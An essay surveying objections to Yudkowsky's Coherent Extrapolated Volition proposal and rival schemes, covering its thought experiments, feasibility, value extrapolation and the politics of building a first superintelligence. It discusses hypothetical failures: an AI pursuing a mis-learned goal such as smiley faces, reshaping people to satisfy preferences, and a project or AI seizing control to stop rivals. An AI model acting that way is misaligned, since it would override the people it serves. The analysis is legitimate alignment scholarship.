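# Objections to coherent extrapolated volition and the alternatives proposed to it, 2004–2013

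## What was coherent extrapolated volition?

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is a proposal about what the first superintelligent AI should do with its power. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) wanted the machine to work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and to act on those wishes where they agree. He argued against giving it a list of moral rules because the people who wrote the list might be wrong.

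Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit he had founded in 2000, which took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. The Institute intended to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to reason and act across most domains) itself. In May 2004 its executive director, Tyler Emerson (2004), reported in *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute* that the development team had two members, including Yudkowsky, and that the Institute was looking for donors to match up to $10,000 towards Yudkowsky's subsistence salary. It had to wait before building the AGI until there was a complete enough theory of what it called "Friendly AI", a superintelligent AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity. Yudkowsky (2001) had already written about Friendly AI at book length in *Creating Friendly AI*. The 2004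 essay revises the part of the theory about what the AI is for.

Yudkowsky put the essay on the wiki of SL4, a transhumanist mailing list. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) explained that the list was for advanced topics and was not a "free speech" list. The essay was first titled "Collective Volition", so critics from 2004 and 2005 write "CV". Yudkowsky (2004) announced it in *Update to Friendly AI theory*, joking that if he heard no objections before the Singularity (the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence), he would assume that the whole species was fine with the plan.

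### Fred and the diamond

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the person helping him knows the diamond is in box B. What would it take to help Fred?

Yudkowsky says the helper could advise Fred to change his mind, open both boxes in front of him, hand over box B, slip the diamond into box A, or let Fred make the mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. Handing Fred box A only because he asked for it does not seem to be help. Fred's *decision* is box A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, which he would choose if he were better informed.

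The essay describes what goes wrong if Fred gets box A in four ways: he will be disappointed; he will later wish he had chosen differently; he wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along and picked A only because of a guess; and he would have picked B if he had known where the diamond was. These all give the same answer here, so it hardly matters which one defines "volition", but in other cases they give different answers. For example, someone who never learns what he missed may be content with an outcome that he would have refused with full information. CEV builds mainly on the last description, what Fred would choose under improved conditions.

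Yudkowsky then gives a much harder example, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and the helper wants to know what Fred's volition is about the code of a Friendly AI. Fred would need years of education before he could answer. Depending on how that education went, he could become any of several different Freds, who would write different programs, and today's Fred might not recognise any of them as himself. Even so, he already has some relevant wishes. He does not know what a solar system or a paperclip is, but he would not want anyone to build a machine that fills the solar system with paperclips.

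To estimate Fred's volition, the AI needs a procedure, which Yudkowsky calls a *dynamic*. It takes in a model of Fred's current mind and facts that Fred lacks, does "something complicated", and outputs the estimate. Yudkowsky admits that the name guarantees nothing, since one could also apply it to a program that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and reads messages in the waving leaves.

### The definition, clause by clause

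In one long sentence that he introduces as "poetic", Yudkowsky defines humanity's coherent extrapolated volition as what people would wish for if they "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". He then adds several conditions on which of those wishes count.

The diamond case illustrates *knew more*. Fred says "box A" because he believes the diamond is there, but once the AI corrects his belief, he predictably says "box B". Fred might, however, refuse to consider that the diamond could be in box B, refuse to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and still be indignant at finding box A empty. In that case Yudkowsky does not claim to know what Fred wants and calls his volition "muddled".

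*Thought faster* covers conclusions that a person would reach with more time. For example, Fred wants to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thinking he would find and prefer a simple method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky declares, arbitrarily by his own account, that the phrase also covers thinking *smarter*, as with a brain that has more neurons. This is a large addition because extra neurons, unlike an extra week of thought, might leave Fred no longer recognisably himself.

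The clause *were more the people we wished we were* changes Fred's desires as well as his beliefs. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI can look inside Fred's mind, and it finds that this is a rationalisation and that Fred simply hates Steve. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes one day to become someone who hates nobody. If the AI extrapolates that hope, the resulting Fred is horrified by his earlier plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. He distinguishes "human", what people are, from "humane", what people, being human, wish they were, and he wants the extrapolation to include both.

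Anybody can check where the diamond is by opening box B, but Steve's case has no comparable test. Yudkowsky suggests that if people could routinely edit their own minds, they would regard regret after an edit much as they regard regret after opening the wrong box. Perhaps they would, but the AI would still have to decide which of Fred's attitudes (the hatred or the wish to be free of it) to use in revising the other. Fred's wish about himself settles that only if one already gives such wishes priority.

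The definition includes *had grown up farther together* because people do not form their views "alone in a padded cell". The AI should model how people argue with and influence one another, both for accuracy and because these influences can make people kinder. It may also decide that some influences are not worth modelling, such as the most appealing trash-talk television show. Yudkowsky concedes that social interaction is probably intractable to predict, but adds that individual volition is no easier.

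Under the remaining conditions, the AI should leave options open where humanity's future depends on choices that people have not yet made. Where people's wishes conflict, it should consider how strong and clear those wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The extrapolation should draw only on the desires that a person would want it to draw on. The procedure should also be able to rewrite or replace itself if people would want that.

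Yudkowsky later said that he meant the word "coherent" as a restriction on the AI, which should act only on the parts of humanity's wishes that cohere. His remark appears in the entry on the subject in the wiki of LessWrong, a community forum that grew up around his writing. Readers often take "coherent" as a prediction that humanity's wishes will agree. Whether enough of them would agree is a separate dispute.

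A second misreading came from Michael Roy Ames, who described collective volition on SL4 as data that the AI consults to find out what humans want. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: Collective Volition: Wanting vs Doing*, agreed that his wording had been confusing but rejected the description. The AI asks what extrapolated humankind would *decide*, and treats its own decision-making as an approximation to that. He argued that a machine with the fixed goal of satisfying human preferences could succeed by altering people until their preferences were easy to satisfy, whereas a machine that approximates humanity's own decision would do this only if humanity would decide on it.

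### Spread, muddle and distance

An extrapolation can go wrong in different ways, and Yudkowsky offers three measures of how much to trust one. He calls the measures ad hoc and expects to replace them.

*Spread* is unpredictability. The AI might be able to predict only a 30% chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow, because the rest depends on chance, unknown facts or calculations too large to carry out. *Muddle* is self-contradiction. If Fred would not want a banana when given one, but would complain bitterly if he were not given one, no action satisfies him. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now, and how firm the steps were that led to it. Fred's actual decision is at zero distance. At short distance, he would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At medium distance, he would need a long education before the answer looked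 obvious, and at long distance he would find it incomprehensible.

Yudkowsky thinks that people helping other people should extrapolate only a short distance from what the other person wants now, because they extrapolate one another badly and are too fond of interfering for someone's "own good". If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his helper should accept that. Yudkowsky allows the AI to extrapolate further because he thinks different precautions apply to it.

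One such precaution is that the AI should need relatively little coherence to rule out a narrow set of futures, but a great deal to steer humanity into one. *Coherence* rises as more people's extrapolated wishes actively agree and as those wishes grow stronger. It falls as more people actively disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. For example, suppose there is an 80% chance that our very distant future selves will place an enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could follow. That may be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake now, but it is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

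A mistaken veto on a narrow set of futures rules out only those futures, while a mistaken command into a narrow set rules out nearly everything else. Doubt about the extrapolation, whether from spread, muddle or distance, should therefore weaken commands much faster than vetoes. Yudkowsky also requires more agreement for a veto the more futures it excludes, so that the AI can't get around the stricter standard for commands by forbidding every outcome but one. If the extrapolation as a whole becomes too chaotic, the AI is supposed to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess.

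### A first step or a place to live

Yudkowsky says he did not intend coherent extrapolated volition as a constitution for the future, with an AI consulting humanity's idealised wishes forever. The idea can sound that way, and he attributes the confusion to having been confused himself.

CEV is meant to be an *initial dynamic*, the first procedure the AI runs. Its main job is to find out what procedure people would want in its place, which might be a better way of extrapolating volition, a legislature, a different kind of AI, or no AI at all. The programmers have to aim for perfection but do not have to achieve it, because a good enough starting procedure can correct their mistakes. But "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum," Yudkowsky writes, and a procedure too poor to answer extremely complex questions about what people want cannot find its own replacement.

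CEV might also be a *Nice Place to Live*, a lasting arrangement under which people spend their lives. For that purpose Yudkowsky would add extra rules. The volition should set a few universal background conditions, comparable to laws of nature, and leave the details of individual lives alone. People should be able to understand these conditions and learn them all in a reasonable time. He finds these rules attractive but argues for keeping all of them out of the initial dynamic. They are guesses, so each adds a chance of error, and they matter only if people want to live inside humanity's volition at all. A rule that programmers have built into the structure is also harder to remove than it would have been to add later.

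Two days after writing the essay, he noticed that he had run these purposes together, and he declared the essay obsolete in its own text. The problem was the rules about coherence and influence. If the initial dynamic requires broad agreement before any large change, it may block a much better procedure that humanity's extrapolated wishes strongly favour, leaving the programmers' first attempt in force. A requirement to compromise is especially hard to remove, because removing it would itself take a compromise. He therefore reclassified those rules as features of a Nice Place to Live. They might still appear in the initial dynamic, but only if they did not obstruct the move to something better.

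The author had therefore demoted the rule about preventing and bringing about, probably the essay's most reassuring safeguard, before most people read the essay. He withdrew less of the rest than some summaries suggest. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an earlier version of the wiki entry, describes him as considering CEV itself obsolete almost immediately, but he called only the essay obsolete. He also noted at the top that the text was not too far from the mark, and he defended the idea for another twenty-odd pages, though he warned that he might scrap it entirely in 2005. This makes the objections harder to weigh, because a criticism of CEV as a permanent government may not apply to CEV as a first step. Replying that it is only a first step doesn't fully answer the criticism, since that step determines who gets to choose the second.

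### What the essay left out

Yudkowsky says the essay describes what he wants, not how to get it. It gives no algorithm for modelling a mind, no formula for weighing one person's strong wish against another's muddled one, and no threshold at which agreement becomes coherence. The AI should estimate what a person's opinion would become if they were given new knowledge, sat and thought for a year, and had fifty years of growing up, without actually putting them through it. He calls writing such an estimator by ordinary programming "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless", so he assumes a generally intelligent AI that can learn how to make the estimate.

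He regarded the omission as a matter of priorities. He divided Friendly AI into three problems: keeping a goal stable while the machine rewrites itself, choosing a good goal, and designing a framework in which the goal means what its programmers think it means. He thought the last was the hardest. An AI trained to make humans smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces, and then nobody's moral philosophy would matter. CEV addresses only the choice of goal, which he worried people would argue about anyway because they enjoy it.

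As an experiment, Yudkowsky required people to donate to the Singularity Institute before speculating on SL4 about what CEV would decide or what sort of world it would create. A donation of $10 allowed 48 hours of argument, $50 a month, $200 a year, and $1,000 unlimited argument until the Singularity. Past donations counted. Technical discussion and pointing out problems were free, but he said he would charge anyone who disguised a speculation by adding "which could be a problem if".

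The boundary is hard to enforce. Many serious worries about CEV concern what it would decide, and nobody can explain why a majority's extrapolated wishes might be dangerous without imagining some of those wishes. When a reader, Philip Sutton, asked what happens if someone disagrees with the result, Yudkowsky first asked whether Sutton was speculating about outcomes, then addressed the question.

Sutton's question comes from the essay's last section, which answers ten "previously asked questions". This section is the earliest record of the objections. Six of the questions came from four named readers, and Yudkowsky labels the other four as frequently asked. Not all the questioners were hostile outsiders. Christian Rovner, who asked how anyone would perform the extrapolation and later pressed the point about coercing minorities, was a volunteer whom Emerson had singled out for thanks that May.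 Samantha Atkins asked why humanity should not improve itself instead of accepting an alien "gift". Other readers asked how accurate the predictions must be, and whether a sufficiently detailed model of a person would itself be a person. Yudkowsky had no settled answer to that last question and told the questioner to ask again in a year.

Most criticism over the next nine years developed one of three complaints already visible in those questions. One was that nobody could build it. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who later proposed a rival scheme, called ideas of this kind "highly science-fictional" in *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, a 2005 message to SL4. He suspected that by the time anyone could build such a machine, humanity would have handed power to its descendants or realised that it never had any.

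Another complaint is that the proposal is ill-defined, because "what we would want if we knew more" may have no single answer for one person, let alone for everyone. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2005) did credit Yudkowsky with no longer using undefined words such as "good" and "mistaken", as the Institute's earlier guidelines had, but he thought the new theory had problems of its own.

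Third, coherent extrapolated volition leaves open whose volition counts. Hibbard objected that the theory discounts the politics that would come before any Singularity. Atkins had asked in 2004 what happens if only a few people have the most desirable volition, and Rovner had asked what happens to a minority when the majority outvotes them.

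## Could it be built?

Critics who said nobody could build coherent extrapolated volition might mean that no machine could do the computation, that Yudkowsky had not explained how to build an AI able to attempt it, or that politics would stop the Singularity Institute from running it. Answering one of these objections usually does not answer the others. For example, a faster computer would not stop a government from seizing the project. But critics often did not separate them. A commenter in the 2010 LessWrong thread *Criticisms of CEV request for links* called the plan "technically and politically infeasible" and compared its documents to wishlists for a benevolent communist government whose leader likes science fiction.

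### The size of the computation

One LessWrong commenter lost confidence in CEV after reading about central planning. The commenter argued that computers can't plan a whole national economy even with linear optimisation, one of the simplest kinds, and that CEV would have to cover everyone's preferences about everything, after first correcting and extending them. Another commenter replied that planners get answers much faster when they relax some of their requirements.

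Yudkowsky had already relaxed some of the requirements in 2004. The fifty years of growing up only define what the AI should estimate, and he thinks much of the detail about individuals may not matter. The AI has to estimate the wishes of a population, which can be easier to predict than those of any one member. In his example, an AI is 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on some proposition, though it might have no idea what a particular person would say. Yudkowsky suggests that this could be enough for "emergency first aid" to civilisation, and even for writing the procedure that replaces CEV.

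The arithmetic partly supports Yudkowsky. If the AI can predict only that each person has an 80% chance of agreeing, and its errors about different people are unrelated, then the share of n people who agree has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / n). With about 2,700 people, this gives 99% confidence in a range of 78% to 82%, and with six billion the range would be far narrower. The four-point range in the example would therefore have to come from errors that affect the predictions for everybody at once, such as a wrong model of how fifty more years of growing up changes a person. Adding people would not reduce such an error, and nobody has observed a person growing up under the conditions Yudkowsky specifies.

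A rough model might well predict that four people in five would want nobody to starve. But the initial dynamic also has to work out what code humanity would want to run next, which involves a huge number of choices, not all of which can be put as yes-or-no questions. Yudkowsky hopes that CEV could settle for a satisfactory answer and leave people to find the best one themselves. He also concedes that extrapolated wishes might be so unpredictable that this "kills CEV as a solution".

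Language models have since made the easier parts of the problem look more feasible. Researchers can give a model a description of a person or group, have it answer survey questions, and compare its answers with those of real people. They could test short extrapolations in the same way, by predicting what people will say after a weekend of reading and discussion. Both tests depend on real people's answers, and nobody has a record of what people would say after learning everything relevant and reflecting for decades. If a model produces a fluent "considered judgement" of that kind, nobody can tell whether it has predicted the person's view or just written something plausible. The claim that the computation is out of reach therefore now looks too strong for many of people's present opinions, but nobody can yet check it for their extrapolated ones.

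### Simulations that might be people

If the AI models Fred closely enough to learn what he would think after fifty more years, the model might be conscious. In that case, the AI would have created a person to answer a question, and would have to keep him running or delete him afterwards. It would be appalling to find out what humanity wants by doing this for six billion people, with several possible futures each.

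Yudkowsky points out that he can imagine other people, at least roughly, without creating anyone, so prediction does not always need a conscious copy. The AI could restrict itself to models too coarse to be conscious. He accepts that this might limit how accurately it can predict an individual, and he again falls back on the statistics of populations. He worries more that the restriction might bias the predictions systematically, prevent the extrapolation from starting, or block it on particular moral questions, such as what counts as a sentient simulation.

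That example is awkward because the AI would need some answer before it could safely begin modelling people. The programmers would have to supply a test for consciousness, although this is the sort of moral decision that Yudkowsky wanted to leave to humanity. They could choose a very cautious test, but that would require coarser models, and if those models misjudge everyone in the same direction, modelling more people won't cancel the error.

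In February 2010 a LessWrong commenter put the problem of avoiding conscious simulations at the top of a list of "scientific miracles" that CEV would need. The commenter thought none of them strictly impossible, but believed this one would take a detailed technical understanding of conscious experience. Perhaps it would take less, since people are confident that an opinion poll isn't conscious without having a theory of consciousness. But they can't be that confident about detailed models of human minds.

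### The rest of the list

The next item on the 2010 list is extracting concepts from a brain. Even if the programmers had an "upload", a working copy of a human brain in a computer, the AI would have to find what the person means by "fair" or "harm" among the simulated neurons, then rewrite its own goals in those terms. A complete record of the brain would not solve this, because it might contain every connection between neurons without labelling any of them.

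The list also calls for a solution to the "ontology problem" in ethics, which concerns what happens to people's values when their picture of the world turns out to be wrong. In Yudkowsky's story of Fred and Steve, for example, Fred hopes to become "a celestial being of pure energy" who hates nobody, then discovers that there are no such beings. He still wishes to be free of hatred. That seems the right reading of Fred, but the AI needs a general rule for what remains of a wish when the beliefs behind it prove false, and the answer is not always so obvious.

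Two further items are how to combine many people's preferences into one decision and how to turn "reflective equilibrium" into a program. The philosopher John Rawls used that term for the state a person reaches by adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they agree. One commenter in the thread suggested that the programmers need only a starting version of each, since CEV can revise its own procedure. This suggestion repeats the idea of an initial dynamic and has the same limit.

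The commenter also asked how an AI could solve philosophical problems that its designers could not conceive. One respondent suggested that there might be no such problems left, since human minds have finite resources for doing philosophy, and somebody with a complete design of a mind might therefore find the remaining problems straightforward. This is very optimistic, and the respondent conceded that it is dangerous to want an AI to solve problems that you don't know how to approach yourself.

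The AI's goal must also stay the same while the AI rewrites its own code, perhaps thousands of times. Yudkowsky called this problem "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint", and the Institute planned to prove mathematically that the AI's main goal would not change. In his December 2005 critique, Hibbard replied that the Institute had published no details of the plan. He also thought that Gödel's incompleteness theorem was an obstacle to it. According to the theorem, any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Hibbard also cited the physicist Roger Penrose's argument that a machine based on such a system must be less capable than a human.

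Some truths are unprovable, but that does not make the stability of one particular goal unprovable, so the difficulty lies elsewhere.

Penrose's argument is also weak support, because it assumes that humans can see truths no consistent machine could prove, which many logicians reject. Gödel's second theorem raises a related but more serious difficulty, because it shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. An AI deciding whether to approve a successor that uses the same system therefore can't prove, in general, that whatever the successor proves is true. Hibbard did not make this argument, but his complaint about the missing details holds even without Gödel's theorems.

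Finally, everything on the list has to work together the first time, because people can test only small parts of the superintelligence in advance. One commenter in the thread pointed out that every plan for superintelligence has this problem, and that programmers can build in test cases, warning signs and human checks. Another thought uploads would make the problem less severe, because one could start with a single upload running at ordinary speed and scale up gradually. Ben Goertzel later argued that his rival scheme had an advantage because people could prototype it. Yudkowsky expected the programmers to tinker with the initial dynamic for years, and to trust no part of the AI until they had seen it work better than they did.

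### What the AI wants while it is growing up

Most of the 2010 list concerns what a finished AI must be able to do, while Hibbard's objection concerns the AI's development. CEV relies on a mature superintelligence to discover its values, and he found nothing in the theory about the values that would guide the AI until then. A young AI can't pursue humanity's extrapolated volition, because it hasn't worked out what that is.

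Hibbard understood the Institute to think such values unnecessary because it would build a "really powerful optimization process", a non-sentient system that steers the world towards a target, instead of a superintelligent mind. He doubted that anyone could build such a system without reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. Human brains and evolution both depend heavily on it. He argued that intelligence without it would be much less efficient, and possibly so inefficient as to be physically impossible.

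The strength of this argument depends on what reinforcement learning means. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) described it as simply a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, and noted that Yudkowsky makes the same separation. In that broad sense, it is hard to imagine an AI without reinforcement learning, but Yudkowsky's optimization process would have it too. If it means learning from reward, as the examples of brains and evolution suggest, language models are some evidence against Hibbard, because they acquire much of their knowledge by predicting text, and developers typically apply reinforcement learning afterwards. Hibbard's question about development remains in either sense, since the young AI must have some motive and Yudkowsky does not say which.

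Yudkowsky would probably not have disputed this. He compared the essay to an explanation of toast rather than of a toaster oven, and he left the toaster oven for later. That is a fair reply to the complaint that the essay lacks a design, but it gives no reason to think a design exists. He also allowed that the problems he was still working on might be "impossible or ill-defined".

A LessWrong commenter later raised a more concrete version of the problem. The AI is unsafe until it has human values, but to get them it apparently has to scan everyone's brain, and one wouldn't trust an unsafe AI to do that. The reply was that the AI could start with the web, conversation and the psychology literature, and use its current estimate of human values to decide how far to go to get more information. This answers the objection about brain scans, but the first estimate must already be good enough to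 stop the AI from using terrible means to improve that estimate.

Hibbard also accused Yudkowsky of a double standard. Yudkowsky had used his smiley-face example to ridicule proposals, including Hibbard's, to train an AI on human happiness. Yet he expected CEV to respond if people screamed. Hibbard questioned why CEV should be able to recognise human emotions if an AI trained on human happiness couldn't tell a person from a doll.

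Hibbard is wrong to infer that Yudkowsky was imagining a stupid machine, though the essay does not spell out why. The AI with the smiley faces could tell people from drawings and still prefer the drawings, if its training had left it with a goal that drawings satisfy. But this possibility makes Hibbard's question about development more pressing, because CEV's programmers would also have to train an AI and would need to know which goal it had learned.

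### Who would get there first?

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Hibbard had already called the Institute's neglect of politics a "fundamental error", quoting the Institute's view that any regulations Congress adopted would probably be "completely unworkable". Yudkowsky's 2004 essay was open to the same objection. He argues there that terrorists and well-meaning university researchers would produce equally deadly AIs if they failed to solve the technical problem, and that the researchers, with millions in venture capital, are far more likely to build one first. He concludes that arguing about politics is a distraction.

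Hibbard took this to mean that the only path to a safe AI was for the Institute to build one first. He found that hard to imagine, because the Institute's well-funded competitors included Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government.

Even if the Institute won, Hibbard expected the US government to take over the project and threaten its staff with prison if they continued or publicised their work. By his account, the government treated George Davida this way after Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977, because his work threatened its ability to break foreign codes. But Hibbard adds that researchers have since published a great deal of work on cryptography and that the government has more or less given up trying to suppress it. That is encouraging for a researcher who fears prison,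 but the Institute's plan fails if many others have the technology too.

In May 2006, Hibbard asked in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* whether the Institute intended to build AI first and take over the world before governments had time to react. If not, he asked, how would anyone enforce its design except through government action? The question is hard for Yudkowsky because he agreed there was a race. He wrote that the Institute had to finish before anyone else threw together an AI that could only improve itself, and that growing computing power made careless projects easier but did nothing to help Friendly AI.

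A project that won the race could keep control of its technology and still lose control of its goal. In *Criticisms of CEV request for links*, a commenter imagines people who fear that the programmers will dismiss their values as incoherent. They form a coalition, seize the "CEV creation bureaucracy", and replace extrapolation with negotiation over the wishes people actually express. The 2010 list ends with a similar worry, that the great powers would demand extra weight for their own citizens' wishes and might start a nuclear war over it. Nobody in these exchanges offers evidence about how likely any of this is.

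### Would a safe shutdown be enough?

Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to "fail visibly and safely" if it proves too chaotic. This is a reasonable reply to many of the technical objections. If the AI can't extract the concepts it needs, or people's futures are too unpredictable, it stops and the programmers have lost some years of work. But this safeguard works only for failures that the AI or its programmers can detect. A biased model that gave a clear, confident and wrong answer might not trigger a shutdown.

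Hibbard doubted that the extrapolation would converge, and he asked how shutting down after a failure to converge would prevent other people from building a superintelligence by other methods.

By Yudkowsky's own account, cancelling the launch would leave humanity in desperate trouble. He writes that the programmers can say no until the final launch and "humanity will be no worse off than before", but he also describes the Earth as already "scheduled to vanish in a puff of tiny smiley faces" at some unknown date. Humanity might also be worse off than before, because a project that got as far as attempting CEV would have most of the software for a superintelligence, and a government or a competitor could take it.

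Yudkowsky allows the programmers at least three tries. If extrapolating humanity fails, they might extrapolate an idealised generic human, or an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people. Another try could help if the problem was whom they chose to extrapolate, but every version fails if the AI can't predict human reflection at all. Each attempt also gives competitors more time.

The AI could instead stay on and stop the other projects. But then it would be exercising enormous power without knowing what humanity wants, which the shutdown was meant to prevent. The remaining option is to persuade governments to stop the other projects. Hibbard thought the Institute's supporters would lose that argument, because voters would be benefiting so much from increasingly intelligent machines. He may have been too pessimistic about voters, but the 2004 essay offers no plan for winning them over.

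## Is there a fact about what a person would want if wiser?

Even with unlimited computing power and a perfect model of Fred's brain, an AI would still need to know what to compute. Several critics thought that "what Fred would want if he knew more" picked out nothing definite, or many different things at once, although it sounds as definite as "the box with the diamond in it". They raised this problem about a single person. Whether different people's extrapolated wishes would agree is a further question, which arises only if each person has such wishes to compare.

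### Fred, Steve and Susie

Yudkowsky excludes Fred's plan to murder Steve from Fred's volition because Fred hopes to outgrow his hatred. He adds that his own ethics would stop him from killing Steve for Fred anyway, so he is asking only whether doing so would count as helping Fred.

Ben Goertzel rewrote the example in *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, the March 2010 blog post that introduced his rival scheme. Fred wants to marry Susie and says it is because she is smart and sexy. He also believes that sex appeal is never a good reason to marry, and he hopes to become a being of pure energy who feels no lust. The AI looks into his mind and finds that he wants Susie because she reminds him of his mother. If the AI extrapolates a Fred with less of this unconscious attraction, that Fred rejects the marriage and is disgusted with his earlier self. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, Fred's volition does not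 include marrying Susie.

Goertzel repeated Yudkowsky's example almost word for word but replaced Fred's wish to murder Steve with a wish to marry Susie. Readers who were happy for the AI to discount the murder may well object when it discounts the marriage. If so, they probably accepted the first verdict because they disapprove of murder, and their agreement gives them no reason to trust the method. Goertzel concludes that Yudkowsky's "volition" has little to do with the ordinary word. In the ordinary sense, he says, Fred's volition is to kill Steve and marry Susie.

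That conclusion is partly about vocabulary, and Yudkowsky could have picked another word. The real difficulty is that the AI reduces Fred's hatred, or his lust, before asking for his opinion. Someone with less hatred will think less of a plan that came from hatred. The AI could instead reduce Fred's admiration for celestial beings and leave his attraction alone, and that Fred would marry Susie and find his old ideal of purity rather sad.

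Yudkowsky changes Fred's hatred and keeps his ideal because he expects Fred's hope of losing the hatred to grow stronger over the years. This is easy to believe in Steve's case. In Susie's case, Fred might give up either Susie or the principle once he heard about his mother. Yudkowsky and Goertzel both stipulate what Fred would give up, so neither explains how the AI would find out.

### Many future Freds

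Goertzel also doubts that there is only one extrapolated Fred. If Fred's aims conflict, he could develop into many different people, depending on what happens to him and on chaotic processes in his own mind. One could define the extrapolated Fred as their average, but different kinds of average can give different answers. Goertzel adds that today's Fred might not regard all of these people, or any of them, as himself.

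The result can depend on how the AI combines the views of a person's extrapolated selves. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the AI extrapolates ten future Freds, who each rate marriage to Susie and single life from 0 to 100. Seven give marriage 60, three give it 10, and all ten give single life 50. If they vote, marriage wins by seven to three. If the AI takes the ordinary mean, marriage scores 45 and loses. If it squares the ratings, averages the squares and takes the square root, marriage scores about 50.5 and narrowly wins. Goertzel lists averages of this last kind, with an adjustable power, among the choices his own scheme leaves open. He suspects that CEV would have just as many open choices if anyone stated it as precisely.

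Yudkowsky had anticipated some of this. He writes that extrapolating Fred's wish to be a better person can increase the spread among possible future Freds, because one undecided question about whom to become may affect millions of later decisions. It can also reduce the spread, since someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were nicer. Instead of averaging the future Freds, the AI can measure how much they disagree and leave the matter open if they disagree too much. That is a good answer when nearly all of them agree, but when they split seven to three, nothing in Fred's mind determines whether that is too much disagreement, so someone else has to decide.

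### When knowledge replaces goals

Goertzel's Fred has conflicting aims from the start. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a 2011 LessWrong post, argues that learning would change the goals even of someone without such a conflict. Its example is a hunter-gatherer who wants to kill a lot of animals and become chief. In other circumstances, he might have become a vegetarian mathematician who wants to know whether a large random board in Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, can end with every cell switched off. It would be odd to say that the hunter really wants to solve this problem without knowing it. According to the post, there is no set of values that he "really" has apart from his circumstances.

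In the diamond case, a new fact helps Fred get what he already wants. According to the post, knowledge also removes some goals and adds others. Its example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Someone might be inclined to cooperate, then study game theory and decide to betray. This could mean that he has learned to pursue his goal more effectively, or that he has lost one goal and gained another.

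A commenter replied that this person has only confused himself. If he cared about not taking advantage of the other player, game theory gives him no reason to stop caring. Another reply was that the post mistakes means for ends, since mathematicians work on such problems because they enjoy puzzles or want status, and hunters want much the same things. This is true at a very general level, but an AI that wants to help the hunter may have to choose between a better hunting ground and a mathematics department, and it can't decide just from knowing that he wants status.

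The post also says that nobody wants to watch a film they already know. A commenter replied that the AI would ask the wiser self what the earlier, less informed self should want, rather than what the wiser self wants now. The commenter added that people often recommend films they don't want to see again.

A fully informed version of a person may not want what the person himself should want. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), by Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Chris Williamson, gives the example of someone going to the cinema. He should look up when the film starts, but a fully informed version of him would already know and have no desire to look. Peter Railton had avoided this problem in 1986 by defining a person's good as what his fully informed self would want him to want in his actual situation.

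Asking for advice deals with the films completely, but it helps much less with the hunter, because the mathematician he might have become could sincerely advise him to take up mathematics. The request settles whose situation the advice is about, but not whose values the adviser should use. If the adviser uses the hunter's values, the AI mainly has to correct the hunter's factual beliefs, and has little use for the parts of CEV that make him more the person he wishes to be. If the adviser uses the mathematician's values, the mathematician's goals have still replaced the hunter's.

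*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) argues for a further limit in Railton's formula. My informed self can't want me to have a desire that would be irrational for me, and there has to be some rational way for me to acquire it. What he could reasonably want for me therefore depends on what he could reliably convey to me. This would rule out a sudden desire for Conway boards in the hunter's case, and also most long-distance extrapolation, because the present self can't understand it.

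### The order of learning

Even if everybody agreed on which facts Fred should learn, his final wish might depend on the order in which he learned them. In an invented example, Fred's village lives by hunting, and he will learn that the animals suffer far more than he thought and that villages which give up hunting tend to break up. He starts out caring equally about the animals and the village, say 5 points each. Whichever fact he learns first makes a strong impression and adds 4 points to the concern it supports. The second adds only 2, because he considers it from his new point of view.

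If Fred learns about the suffering first, he ends with 9 points for the animals and 7 for the village. He wants the hunting to stop and hopes the village can find another reason to stay together. If he learns about the villages first, he ends with 9 for the village and 7 for the animals, and he wants the hunt to continue with quicker weapons. Both Freds know the same facts. Each is also glad his education went as it did, so the AI can't choose between them by asking whether they approve in hindsight.

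Better reasoning would not necessarily help. A reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, reaches the same beliefs whatever order the evidence comes in. But the two Freds may agree exactly about how much animals suffer and how often villages break up, and still differ in how much they care, which Bayes' rule doesn't determine. The AI might give Fred both facts at once, but people don't learn that way, so it would have to decide how he would respond. Or it could try both orders, but that would leave it with two versions of Fred to combine.

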